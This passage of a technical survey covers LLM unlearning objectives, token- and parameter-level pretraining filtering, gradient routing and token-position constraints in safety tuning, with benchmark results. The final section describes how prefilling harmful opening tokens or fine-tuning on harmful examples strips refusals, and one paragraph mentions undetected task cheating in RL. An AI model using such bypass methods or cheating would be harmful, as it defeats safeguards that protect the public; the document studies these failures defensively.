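After choosing which tokens to suppress, a trainer still has to decide how much to lower their probabilities and when to stop. Experiments on TOFU suggest that these decisions matter about as much as the choice of tokens.

### Why gradient ascent runs away

Gradient ascent minimizes log p, where p is the model's probability for the observed token. This loss has no minimum, and its gradient with respect to the token's logit, 1 − p, grows as p falls, as in the earlier example with "Lagos". When p is one in a million, the gradient is almost 1, so the updates keep interfering with other contexts long after the model has stopped producing the token.

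Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, blame the factor 1/p that appears when the gradient of log p is written as (1/p)∇p. In one of their runs, this factor passed 10¹⁷ about halfway through. However, the derivative of p with respect to the token's logit is p(1 − p), so the factor cancels. The resulting gradient on the logit is 1 − p, which stays bounded but does not fade as p falls.

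### Saturation weights

The simplest remedy is to multiply the loss by a power of p. Wang and colleagues call this weighted gradient ascent, or WGA. The loss on a token becomes

p^β log p

with β above zero. Its derivative with respect to p is

p^(β−1) · (1 + β log p)

which is zero when log p = −1/β. The loss therefore has its minimum at p = e^(−1/β), where its value is −1/(eβ). The minimum lies at a probability of 0.37 for β = 1, 0.61 for β = 2 and 0.87 for β = 7, so a smaller β allows stronger suppression. Below the minimum the gradient changes sign, and training raises the probability again.

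This minimum exists only if the trainer differentiates the weight p^β along with log p. Koh and colleagues instead write the saturation weight as a fixed factor, so the downward push on the logit is p^β(1 − p), which shrinks toward zero as p approaches zero but never changes sign. The table compares the downward pushes for β = 1.

| Probability p | Gradient ascent | Saturation weight held fixed | Saturation weight differentiated |
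|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.04 |

If small steps could move the logits directly, the fixed weight would need about 40 times as many steps as gradient ascent to lower a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.01, and about 400 times as many to lower it from 0.01 to 0.001. As a result, suppression practically stops in a run of ordinary length.

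Yüce and colleagues describe β as setting the probability at which suppression ends. Their tuned value on TOFU, β = 7, puts the loss minimum at a token probability of 0.87. A model that gave every target token that much probability would still recite the answers, but their training lowered extraction strength on the forget set from 0.706 to 0.035. Their code therefore probably treats the weight as a constant when computing gradients.

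### The weight inside NPO

Negative preference optimization (NPO) compares the probability P of a whole answer with its probability P₀ under the original model. Its loss is

(2/β) · log(1 + (P/P₀)^β)

and differentiating gives w∇log P, with

w = 2P^β / (P^β + P₀^β)

NPO is therefore gradient ascent with a saturation weight. The weight starts at 1 and falls toward zero as the answer becomes less likely than it originally was. As β approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

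All tokens in an answer share this weight. If training halves the probability of each token in a 20-token answer, P falls by a factor of about a million. With β = 1, the weight is then about two millionths, and training on that answer nearly stops. With β = 0.1, close to the values that Yüce and colleagues' search selected, the weight is still 0.4. The shared weight can also stop training before the fact itself is suppressed, if P has fallen mainly because some ordinary words became unlikely. Wang and colleagues' token-level version, TNPO, avoids this by computing each token's weight from that token's probability.

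### Measuring the effect on retained text

Wang and colleagues compared unlearning objectives by the inner product of two gradients, which they call the gradient effect, or G-effect:

e = ∇R · ∇L

Here L is the unlearning loss on the forget set and R is the ordinary loss on the chosen text. A step with learning rate η changes R by about −ηe. The trainer wants e to be strongly negative on the forget set, so that the loss there rises, and zero or positive on retained text. The same inner product determines whether gradient projection edits an update.

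When Llama-2-7B unlearned 10 TOFU authors by gradient ascent over about 60 steps, the G-effect on the forget set reached about −350,000, and the effect on retained text was at least as large. Most of the damage occurred between steps 20 and 40, with the largest effects in the early layers. Before step 20, the model was forgetting the target faster than it was losing other text, so stopping at step 20 would have avoided most of the damage.

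WGA, and NPO with β = 1 or 2, reduced the harm to retained text far more than they reduced forgetting. Wang and colleagues compare the benefit of WGA to early stopping. TNPO kept the harm close to zero at most steps. RMU harmed retained text about as much as forget text, and its behavior depended heavily on the choice of layer. Training on a replacement answer worked only at first, and later steps helped the model relearn the original.

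Every objective still had a negative overall effect on retained text. Even small harms add up, so the trainer still needs a retain term. Wang and colleagues tested three such terms with NPO, and the KL penalty protected retained text most strongly. The G-effect estimates the result of only one small step and, like gradient projection, covers only the average over retained text.

The next table shows extraction strength after Llama-2-7B unlearned 20 authors with a KL penalty. Wang and colleagues did not use this test's retained examples in the unlearning run, so the test is harder than one on examples the model was just trained on.

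| Method | Forget set (lower is better) | Retained text (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.831 | 0.828 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Replacement answers | 0.844 | 0.557 |
| NPO | 0.139 | 0.130 |
| RMU | 0.019 | 0.258 |
| TNPO | 0.019 | 0.453 |
| WGA | 0.029 | 0.664 |

Neither WGA nor TNPO is designed to identify the tokens that carry a fact. For example, in an answer about "the illustrious Irwin Literary Prize", TNPO gave a low weight to the first part of "Irwin" and a fairly high one to "his". TNPO's advantage over NPO probably comes from being able to stop lowering one token's probability while still lowering another's.

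### Saturation and importance

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, tested giving more weight either to tokens the model has not yet forgotten (saturation) or to tokens that carry the fact (importance). For importance, they labelled the key words in TOFU by hand and gave them a fixed weight of 0.7, and the other words 0.3. For saturation, they used a weight of p/(p + 1), which falls as the model forgets.

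The paper describes saturation weighting as preserving more and importance weighting as forgetting more, but its numbers show the reverse. For Llama-2-7B, extraction strength on retained text was 0.408 with importance and 0.386 with saturation. On the forget set, where lower is better, it was 0.092 with importance and 0.057 with saturation. Multiplying the two weights gave the best retention, 0.428, with forgetting in between at 0.065. The experiment therefore supports combining the two weights but doesn't establish which is better alone.

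Since labelling by hand is slow, their final method, SatImp, uses 1 − p as a stand-in for importance:

w = p^β₁ · (1 − p)^β₂

This weight peaks at p = β₁/(β₁ + β₂), which is 0.83 for the main setting of β₁ = 5 and β₂ = 1. Smooth weights worked better than masks that kept a fixed share of tokens, and per-token weights generally worked better than one weight per answer or batch.

On TOFU, SatImp preserved slightly more of the retained text than WGA but removed slightly less of the forget set. After Llama-2-7B unlearned 20 authors, extraction strength with SatImp was 0.667 on retained text and 0.015 on the forget set, compared with 0.647 and 0.003 with WGA. On WMDP, in runs that apparently used no retain text, both methods reduced accuracy on hazardous biology to the level of guessing. They also reduced MMLU accuracy from 58.5% to 32.0% with SatImp and 29.6% with WGA. Guessing on MMLU gives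 25%.

### Targeted Information Forgetting and entropy weighting

Even when Zhou and colleagues restricted NPO to the words ChatGPT had marked as unwanted, the model still lost 74% of its utility on TOFU. The loss on the unmarked words rose during training, although no term in the objective was meant to make those words less likely. Masking them had removed their direct gradients but not the interference from the target words.

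Targeted Information Forgetting therefore trains the model to keep predicting the unmarked words. For the marked words, it replaces NPO with a loss that lowers only the target token's logit. If a step could change that one logit alone, the other tokens' probabilities would rise in proportion to their existing values, with no squeezing effect.

The method kept 70% of utility after forgetting 20 TOFU authors, and its forgetting was the best among the methods compared. It did less well on MUSE, a benchmark for removing news articles and the Harry Potter books. Without training on retain text, its score for retained knowledge of the news fell to zero, as it did with gradient ascent and NPO. With that training, it scored 43.7 on retained knowledge and NPO scored 42.4. But NPO lowered the score for targeted knowledge from 63.7 to 45.0, while the method lowered it only to 54.7.

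Koh and colleagues kept plain gradient ascent but weighted tokens by entropy. After unlearning 20 authors with this method, Llama-3.2-1B gave the informative words an average probability of 0.415, the same as a model never trained on those authors. Uniform gradient ascent left the probability at 0.578. On WMDP, they compared methods at settings that lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's MMLU accuracy from 45% to about 35%. Accuracy on hazardous biology was 36.5% with entropy weights and 39.8% with uniform weights, a small improvement compared with the loss of about 10 points on MMLU.

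In these TOFU results, a model scores higher the more it resembles one that never learned the facts. Yüce and colleagues instead tested whether they could still extract the facts from the model, and entropy weighting did less well on that test.

### Separating token choice from loss shape

In the earlier comparison by Yüce and colleagues, labelled targets and a saturation weight worked far better together than either did alone. The same experiment tested the weights that ATWU learns. Forgetting and damage are again percentage drops in judged answer quality. The forget score uses the most accurate answer to any of several rephrasings of a question, with or without retained examples in the prompt, and the retain score is an average. Net unlearning quality is forgetting minus damage, or zero if damage is larger.

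The table shows net quality after Llama-3.2-1B unlearned 20 TOFU authors.

| Token weights | Plain gradient ascent | Saturated loss | Saturated loss with the score in the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens equal | 24.8 | 41.5 | same as saturated |
| Learned by ATWU | 27.2 | 58.5 | 78.1 |
| Labels | 39.5 | 86.2 | same as saturated |

Labels alone added 14.7 points and saturation alone added 16.7. Together they added 61.4, about twice the sum of the separate gains.

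The tuned settings suggest why saturation and labels work so well together. The automated search set the coefficient of the forget loss to 0.15 times that of the retain loss for uniform gradient ascent, and to about 1.5 times for WGA. An unbounded loss needs a small coefficient to protect the rest of the model, but training may then end before the model has forgotten the facts under every phrasing. Saturation allows much stronger updates at the start, and labels keep those updates from targeting words such as "writes" and "genre".

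Other ways of choosing tokens did no better with plain gradient ascent. Selective Unlearning, Wan and colleagues' method of comparing two assistant models, scored 27.2 with language models as assistants and 39.7 with n-gram counts. Entropy weighting scored 39.4. NPO, which does not select tokens, scored 54.6, and SatImp scored 60.7.

The last column of the table needs a closer look. With s for a token's learned score, ATWU's final loss is

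s · p^(βs) · log p

Putting the score in the exponent gives uncertain tokens a larger weight, because the token's probability p is below 1 and the score makes the exponent smaller. Yüce and colleagues instead say that it gives these tokens a smoother, weaker update. With β = 7, a token with a score of 0.5 and a probability of 0.5 has a weight of 0.004 under the ordinary saturated loss and 0.044 under the new one. Forgetting rose from 61.9 to 84.4 and damage rose from 3.4 to 6.3, which is consistent with a stronger update. Lowering β in the ordinary saturated loss might have produced some of the same gain.

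Learning the scores was also sensitive to the training setup. In runs with an earlier version of the code, ATWU reached a net quality of 66.6 when it updated the scorer once for every five model updates, but only 35.4 when it updated both together. Without the penalty that holds the average score near a preset fraction, forgetting stayed around 50, about the level of uniform WGA. A fresh copy of the model trained with the finished scorer, without updating the scorer further, reached 71.6.

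The learned scores also helped other losses. On RWKU, they raised NPO's net quality from 8.5 to 18.9. In this test, Yüce and colleagues rescaled the scores to keep the average weight in each text at 1, so the gain is unlikely to have come from a weaker forget loss. Even with the learned scores, NPO remained far below WGA, which reached 51.9 without them.

### Results on TOFU and RWKU

In their main comparison, Yüce and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B for 20 TOFU authors and the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-Mini for ten real people from RWKU. JensUn, the method from *Unlearning That Lasts*, trains on whole answers rather than selected tokens.

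| Method | TOFU forgetting | TOFU damage | TOFU net | RWKU forgetting | RWKU damage | RWKU net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 39.7 | 17.3 | 22.4 | 81.9 | 36.7 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 48.0 | 5.0 | 43.0 | 47.6 | 39.1 | 8.5 |
| WGA | 66.8 | 4.8 | 62.1 | 78.0 | 26.1 | 51.9 |
| SatImp | 78.6 | 3.0 | 75.6 | 77.3 | 29.3 | 48.0 |
| RMU | 87.2 | 1.3 | 85.9 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
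| JensUn | 98.0 | 9.6 | 88.3 | 85.4 | 36.1 | 49.3 |
| ATWU | 95.2 | 3.5 | 91.7 | 81.4 | 22.7 | 58.7 |

ATWU had the highest net quality on both benchmarks. On TOFU, JensUn scored higher than RMU, but Yüce and colleagues name RMU as the runner-up because JensUn produced broken text. JensUn's responses to ordinary instructions were highly repetitive and won only 11% of comparisons with the original model's responses, where 50% would mean equal quality.

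RWKU was much harder, and even ATWU lost nearly a quarter of its score on related facts that it should have kept. The forget set consisted of paragraphs about the ten people, whereas the test consisted of questions about them. Yüce and colleagues had to use text about ten other people as the retain set, and this text may not cover the facts closest to the targets.

ATWU was weak on very small forget sets. When Llama-3.2-1B had to forget only two TOFU authors, ATWU's net quality was 29.5, compared with 72.2 for DPO, an older method.

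### Tuning, single runs and misleading metrics

RMU's second place on TOFU is surprising because the method dates from 2024, does not weight tokens, and did worse than NPO in most of Wang and colleagues' tests. Yüce and colleagues attribute the difference to tuning. Their automated search, which ran up to 50 trials per method on TOFU, chose the network's fourth layer for RMU, whereas Wang and colleagues had used the 21st layer of Llama-2-7B.

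Extraction strength on retained text was 0.989 for tuned RMU and 0.927 for tuned NPO, compared with 0.258 and 0.130 in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Tuning may not account for the whole gap, since the models and retained examples also differed. Still, a new token-weighting method can easily look better than it is when compared with poorly tuned older methods.

Each of Yüce and colleagues' final scores comes from a single training run. ATWU's score on the small model changed from 66.6 to 78.1 between two versions of the code and settings, more than its 5.8-point lead over RMU. Labels alone (39.5) and saturation alone (41.5) are therefore effectively tied. The gain from combining them is much too large to dismiss in the same way.

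The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, is probably a smaller source of error. Its grades matched those of human graders on about 96% of 440 answers, with nearly equal numbers of mistakes in each direction. The definition of net quality matters more because it uses the worst case on the forget set but only the average on the retain set, so a method can completely erase a few retained facts and barely lower its score.

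Cheaper metrics such as extraction strength can be badly wrong. It requires an exact match to the end of the answer, so a model that gets every word right except the last scores zero, the same as a model that never learned the answer. This helps explain how the noun-only method nearly matched ATWU on extraction strength with less than half its net quality. Yüce and colleagues still used extraction strength to tune every method on TOFU because a single judged evaluation cost about $180. As a result, some methods may have ended up with settings that hide the original wording instead of removing the fact.

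MMLU has the opposite weakness, since it can miss severe damage. In the TOFU run where JensUn left the model writing repetitive text, the model's MMLU accuracy fell only from 66.6% to 65.3%.

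## Masking tokens or parameters while a model is learning

Removing content from a trained model usually damages other knowledge. During pretraining, the model hasn't yet learned the unwanted content, so giving that text a weight of zero may be enough. But the trainer has to label billions of tokens in advance, and a labeling mistake may not show up until after an expensive training run.

### Filtering single tokens

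Most pretraining filters remove whole documents. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes one for text about biological threats. A list of suspicious terms flags documents, and a small classifier then checks only those, using about 0.83% as much compute as training the model. Such filters can be imprecise. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier caught 98% of the hazardous biology, only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous, and filtering removed more than 8% of the training data.

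In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens in the training data. They tried to keep models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology. They chose medicine rather than weapons because the models they could train were too small to know enough about real weapons for that knowledge to be tested.

To label tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down another model's internal activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to one topic. They identified 600 medical features in Gemma 2 9B and counted a token as medical if at least two of these features were far more active than usual. They then spread the label to adjacent tokens with at least one active medical feature, so that it could cover all of "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter".

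Labeling the whole corpus this way would have cost too much, so Rathi and Radford trained a small classifier on 8.2 million labeled tokens. The classifier reads the text in both directions, since "virus" can be a medical or a computing term depending on the words around it. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.894 out of 1.

They then tried two kinds of filtering, loss masking and removal. Loss masking gives medical tokens a weight of zero but leaves them in the context. Removal also gives them a weight of zero, but replaces each one with a placeholder so the model never sees it. Loss masking keeps the text coherent, but the model can still learn something about medical words when they help predict the words that follow.

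In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering preserved more biology knowledge than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge. A document filter has to discard the harmless sentences in a medical article and keep the medical sentence in an article about hydroponics.

The advantage grew with model size. Rathi and Radford found that at 1.8 billion parameters, their largest size, an unfiltered model needed about 1/30 of the compute of a document-filtered model to reach the same loss on medical text, and less than 1/7,000 of the compute of a model trained with token removal. The token-filtered models also scored near chance on two medical exams, which is useful evidence because loss can exaggerate the effect of a method that acts directly on it. These models did slightly worse on biology and no worse on other subjects.

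In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found that document filtering also became more effective as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that small models improve on any subject mainly by learning general language, which they can learn equally well from harmless text, while larger models gain more specialized knowledge, which they would have learned from the removed text. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from the few examples that filtering misses.

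### Relearning and refusals

The factor of 7,000 measures pretraining compute, not how much harder the knowledge is to restore. Rathi and Radford tested the latter by fine-tuning their 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model's loss. Models trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens as models treated with RMU, which removes knowledge after training. Models trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and those trained with token removal needed 13 times as many.

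*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) later found a smaller advantage for token removal over document filtering. Relearning took 1.26 times as many tokens after token removal as after document filtering at 113 million parameters, and 2.16 times as many at 1 billion. Even the larger model needed only 230,000 tokens, about a thousandth of a percent of its pretraining data. Some of this quick recovery may come from learning how medical papers are written. After a much longer attack, the token-filtered model still did worse on medical questions than the document-filtered one.

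Glarou and Jaggi made medical knowledge much harder to relearn by adding gradient ascent to document filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that raised the loss on some of the removed medical documents. At 1 billion parameters, relearning took 2.09 million tokens, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Loss on general text was 0.01 higher than without filtering, compared with 0.06 higher for token removal. Gradient ascent can ruin a finished model, but here the ordinary training after each ascent step could repair much of the damage.

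Filtering might also make a model harder to control, because it has to recognize a dangerous request to refuse it. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. On new health questions, the model trained with token removal refused twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

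Rathi and Radford think the model learns to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. This works for refusing an entire subject but not for finer distinctions. For example, filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at telling neurology from infectious disease.

### Understanding text without learning to write it

In some applications a model should learn from risky text. A content moderation system has to recognize insults without producing them. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, propose a method called SLUNG for this purpose. With T for the set of risky tokens, the loss is

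L = Σ_{t∉T} ℓₜ + Σ_{t∈T} uₜ

All tokens stay in the context. In the masked version uₜ is zero, which makes it the same as loss masking. The unlikelihood version uses

uₜ = −log(1 − pₜ)

where pₜ is the model's probability for the risky token. The gradient of this term with respect to the token's logit is pₜ, so the downward push fades as the token becomes unlikely, unlike the push under gradient ascent.

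Wang and colleagues tested SLUNG on the last 4 billion tokens of OLMo 1B's pretraining, replacing about 5% of the text with Reddit posts that had failed a toxicity filter. A classifier scored each sentence for toxicity. The masked version gave zero weight to 115 million of the 212 million Reddit tokens. The unlikelihood version penalized only the 34 million in the most clearly toxic sentences, because penalizing more had slightly degraded the model.

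Ordinary training on the Reddit posts produced the most toxic model. Models trained with either version of SLUNG wrote less toxic text and were better than that model at recognizing toxic comments, as measured by a linear classifier on their activations. Training only on the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, so the model had to see toxic text to learn to recognize it. In a separate test, however, adding more toxic text made the masked model's output somewhat more toxic, although the increase was much smaller than under ordinary training.

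Neither version affected perplexity on ordinary web text. On harmless Reddit posts, perplexity was 17.1 with the mask, 17.4 with ordinary training and 17.9 with the unlikelihood loss. Labeling whole sentences probably contributes to this difference, because the unlikelihood loss pushes hardest against the words the model predicts most confidently, many of which are ordinary.

A second experiment used TOFU and treated the invented authors' names as risky tokens.

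| Training | Answers containing a name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| SLUNG, masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| SLUNG, unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The models learned facts about people but hardly ever wrote their names, usually using "he" or "she" instead. They gave about a quarter fewer correct answers than models trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

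A model trained with loss masking still learns to understand the masked words. This is useful for moderation but makes the method less suitable for dangerous knowledge, because the model has less left to relearn. That may be why Rathi and Radford could restore medical knowledge with about a quarter as many tokens after loss masking as after removal.

### Gradient routing

A trainer can let the model learn from text in a part of the network that will later be deleted, instead of excluding the text. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach. The model makes its predictions as usual, but masks on the gradients determine which parts of the network each token can update.

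In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues restricted learning from the token "California" to a single dimension of the network's activations in 13 of its 20 layers. After training, that dimension was also closely associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had applied no mask to those words. They call this absorption. Once part of the network can predict something, it reduces the error on related text, so the rest of the network gets a weaker training signal to learn the same thing.

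For example, suppose a model has an ordinary parameter a and a parameter b reserved for deletion, and the log-odds of a forbidden fact are a + b. Both start at zero, so the fact has a probability of 0.5. Labeled examples update only b and raise it to 4, which brings the probability to 0.982. If the model then sees an unlabeled example of the fact, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to a is 1 − 0.982 = 0.018. Without the earlier training of b, it would have been 0.5, or 28 times as large. Because the unlabeled example barely changes a, deleting b removes most of what the model knew about the fact.

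Absorption depends on both parameters being active when the model trains on an unlabeled example. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, an architecture in which separate modules handle forget and retain text and only one is active at a time. When some forget examples had no label, DEMix's retain module learned from them, and deleting the forget module no longer removed the knowledge.

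They also tested a 0.7-billion-parameter model, routing just 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome". Deleting the reserved part initially damaged the whole model. After brief retraining, the loss on virology papers was 0.18 higher than before the deletion, and the loss on general text was 0.03 higher. The gap remained when they left the 20 words out of the loss calculation, so the effect was not limited to those words. But the relearning test was a mild attack because it used only two virology documents.

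### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking. For a 254-million-parameter model, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer. Training treats three kinds of text differently:

| Text | Prediction | Parameters updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled forget | Whole network | Reserved only |
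| Labeled retain | Reserved parameters set to zero | Ordinary only |
| Unlabeled | Whole network | All |

At the end, the trainer permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero. Training on retain text with those parameters already at zero prepares the model for this deletion.

The original method blocks gradients at the activations. This also changes the gradients that reach earlier layers and lets forget text update some parameters outside the reserved part. Selective Gradient Masking instead computes all the gradients normally and then discards those for the ordinary parameters.

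Shilov and colleagues tested the method with missing labels by training a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to forget. When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabeled, the training data included 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. After deletion, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. This share stayed below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabeled, and it was lower in larger models. With data filtering, the share is 100% by definition, because the model learns as usual from every Spanish token the filter misses.

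Measurements of gradient size partly support the absorption explanation. Unlabeled Spanish text mainly updated the reserved parameters. But it updated the ordinary parameters almost as strongly as English text did, so the direction of those updates must also matter.

A more realistic test used Wikipedia, with biology articles as the forget set. One filter removed only those articles, and a stricter one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss, and then how many fine-tuning steps were needed to restore the unfiltered model's loss on biology.

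| Method | Biology | Related fields | General knowledge | Steps to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, biology only | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Filter, related fields too | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |

Filtering improves general knowledge because the compute it saves goes to training on more general text. Shilov and colleagues therefore also compared the Selective Gradient Masking model to a less thoroughly trained biology-only filter model that was equally good at general knowledge. The two relearned biology in about the same number of steps, so Selective Gradient Masking was about as resistant to relearning as filtering. The RMU model relearned biology in only 50 steps.

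In principle, a developer could give vetted users the complete model and everyone else the version with the reserved parameters deleted. This didn't work well with the default settings, because even the complete model learned little biology. Its biology loss corresponded to 85% less compute than the unfiltered model used. Reserving more hidden units and letting biology text update some shared parameters shrank that reduction to 30%, and deleting the reserved parameters still raised it to 88%.

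Roland and colleagues tested this use with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language. Deleting modules from a single trained model gave results close to those of five separately filtered models, at a fifth of the training compute. They found this in models of up to 5 billion parameters, but did not test whether the modules stay separate after later training as an assistant.

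### Missed labels

A token mask selects which tokens the model learns from, while a parameter mask selects which parameters those tokens can update. The difference matters most when a forbidden passage is unlabeled, because under a token mask it then trains the whole model at full weight. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in random labeling errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by filtering more aggressively, but this somewhat weakened the model's other abilities.

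Under a parameter mask, absorption limits the damage from unlabeled data. When Roland and colleagues left half of their data unlabeled, the model trained on filtered data was as good at the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model trained with 85% of the compute. With deletable modules, the figure was 60%, a clear improvement, though much of the knowledge remained.

The errors in these tests were mostly random, but a real classifier may always miss the same kind of text. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* that routing could still work in that case. Their monitor detected only one way of cheating on a task, but deleting the reserved parameters nearly eliminated the undetected ways too.

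Absorption does not provide this protection if a forbidden passage is labeled as retain. Selective Gradient Masking then sets the reserved parameters to zero, so the model has to learn the passage with its ordinary parameters alone. In the example with two parameters, the push on a returns to 0.5. A trainer should therefore leave doubtful text unlabeled. The opposite error, labeling harmless text as forbidden, does harm under both masks, because a token mask keeps the model from learning to predict that text and a parameter mask stores what the model learns from it in the parameters that will be deleted.

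### Capabilities that follow from harmless text

Neither mask reliably removes a capability that the model can work out from permitted text. Suppose one harmless article explains that A causes B, another that B causes C, and only forbidden text states that A causes C. A token mask hides the third statement, but a capable model can combine the other two. A parameter mask has the same weakness if the harmless articles have retain labels, because the ordinary parameters then store both facts and remain after the deletion.

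Cloud and colleagues hope that routing can isolate a narrower set of abilities than filtering can, but acknowledge that removing one ability may necessarily harm others that depend on the same knowledge. They give the example of biological weapons, since general biology includes much of the knowledge needed to build them. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) points out that even a perfect filter only makes the model independent of the excluded data, and that safe data can still support the harmful task.

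In the Wikipedia experiment, most of the articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science were unlabeled, so the reserved parameters could absorb some of the biology in them. Selective Gradient Masking removed more biology than the biology-only filter did, but its compute penalty in those related fields was 38%, compared with 7% for the filter. We can't tell from the loss figures alone how much of that difference was biology the trainer wanted to remove and how much was useful medicine or chemistry.

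## Token positions in safety tuning

Besides filtering data, developers usually train a model after pretraining to refuse harmful requests. Later fine-tuning can weaken those refusals, even when the new data are harmless. Refusal looks like a good case for selective weighting because it seems to depend on the first few tokens of each answer. If it does, a trainer could limit how much fine-tuning changes the model's predictions at those positions without constraining the rest.

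### Shallow safety alignment

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared chat models with their base models. They gave each pair harmful answers to 330 harmful requests and measured the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at each token position. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

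Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Such an opening prevents most harmful answers even in models without safety tuning. The base model Llama-2-7B answered harmfully 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when its answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had evidently learned in pretraining how a refusal continues.

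The probability of a harmful answer is the product of its token probabilities, so training can make the whole answer unlikely by lowering only the first token's probability. If the first harmful token has probability 0.001 and the rest of the answer then has probability 0.5, the full answer has probability 0.0005. But once the first token is present, the rest still has probability 0.5. When the first five tokens of an answer were already harmful, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42% of cases, and with 40 such tokens it did so in 57%.

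Qi and colleagues suggest that training leaves this gap because people who write example refusals don't start with a harmful sentence and then switch to refusing. They also suggest that in reinforcement learning, a model that almost always opens with a refusal rarely receives a penalty for what it would write after a harmful opening.

Fine-tuning that removes refusals also changes the model's predictions most at the same positions. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples, the loss and the gradient were both largest at the first few tokens. This fits the earlier result that the gradient on a target token's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, since the chat model gives a compliant opening very little probability. The rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within a few steps.

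### A separate constraint for each position

Qi and colleagues then designed a fine-tuning loss that limits drift at each position separately. With p for the current model's probability of the observed token and p₀ for the original chat model's, the loss at position t is

(2/βₜ) · log(1 + (p₀/p)^βₜ)

Its gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by

wₜ = 2p₀^βₜ / (p₀^βₜ + p^βₜ)

This is the weight in NPO with p and p₀ swapped, applied to single tokens. It starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was originally, at a rate set by the constant βₜ.

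| Increase in the token's probability | Weight with β = 0.1 | Weight with β = 0.5 | Weight with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 100 times | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.0002 |

Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for all later ones. The weight depends on the ratio of a token's current probability to its original one, so it slows training sharply only on tokens that the original model found unlikely, such as a compliant opening to a harmful request. If a token's original probability was 0.5, that probability can at most double, so the weight never falls below 0.4. Unlike a KL penalty, the weight cannot bring a token's probability back down after it has risen too far.

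The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, averaged over three runs. Harmful responses are shown as percentages. The task score is word overlap with the correct output for summaries and queries, and accuracy for mathematics.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful: before | Harmful: ordinary | Harmful: constrained | Task: before | Task: ordinary | Task: constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 1.5 | 88.9 | 4.6 | – | – | – |
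| Dialogue summaries | 1.5 | 23.4 | 3.2 | 25.5 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 1.5 | 15.4 | 3.2 | 14.9 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 25.5 | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The constraint preserved most refusals with little loss of performance, except in mathematics, where it reduced the improvement by about a quarter. When Gemma-1.1-7B-IT was trained on harmful examples, the constraint cut its rate of harmful responses from 81.6% to 1.9%. Training on the harmless data sets barely weakened Gemma's refusals even without the constraint, so the evidence that the constraint helps with harmless data comes from Llama.

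### Why the early tokens change most

The loss in safety training covers every token of a refusal, so it is not obvious why the later positions change so little. Two later papers offer different explanations.

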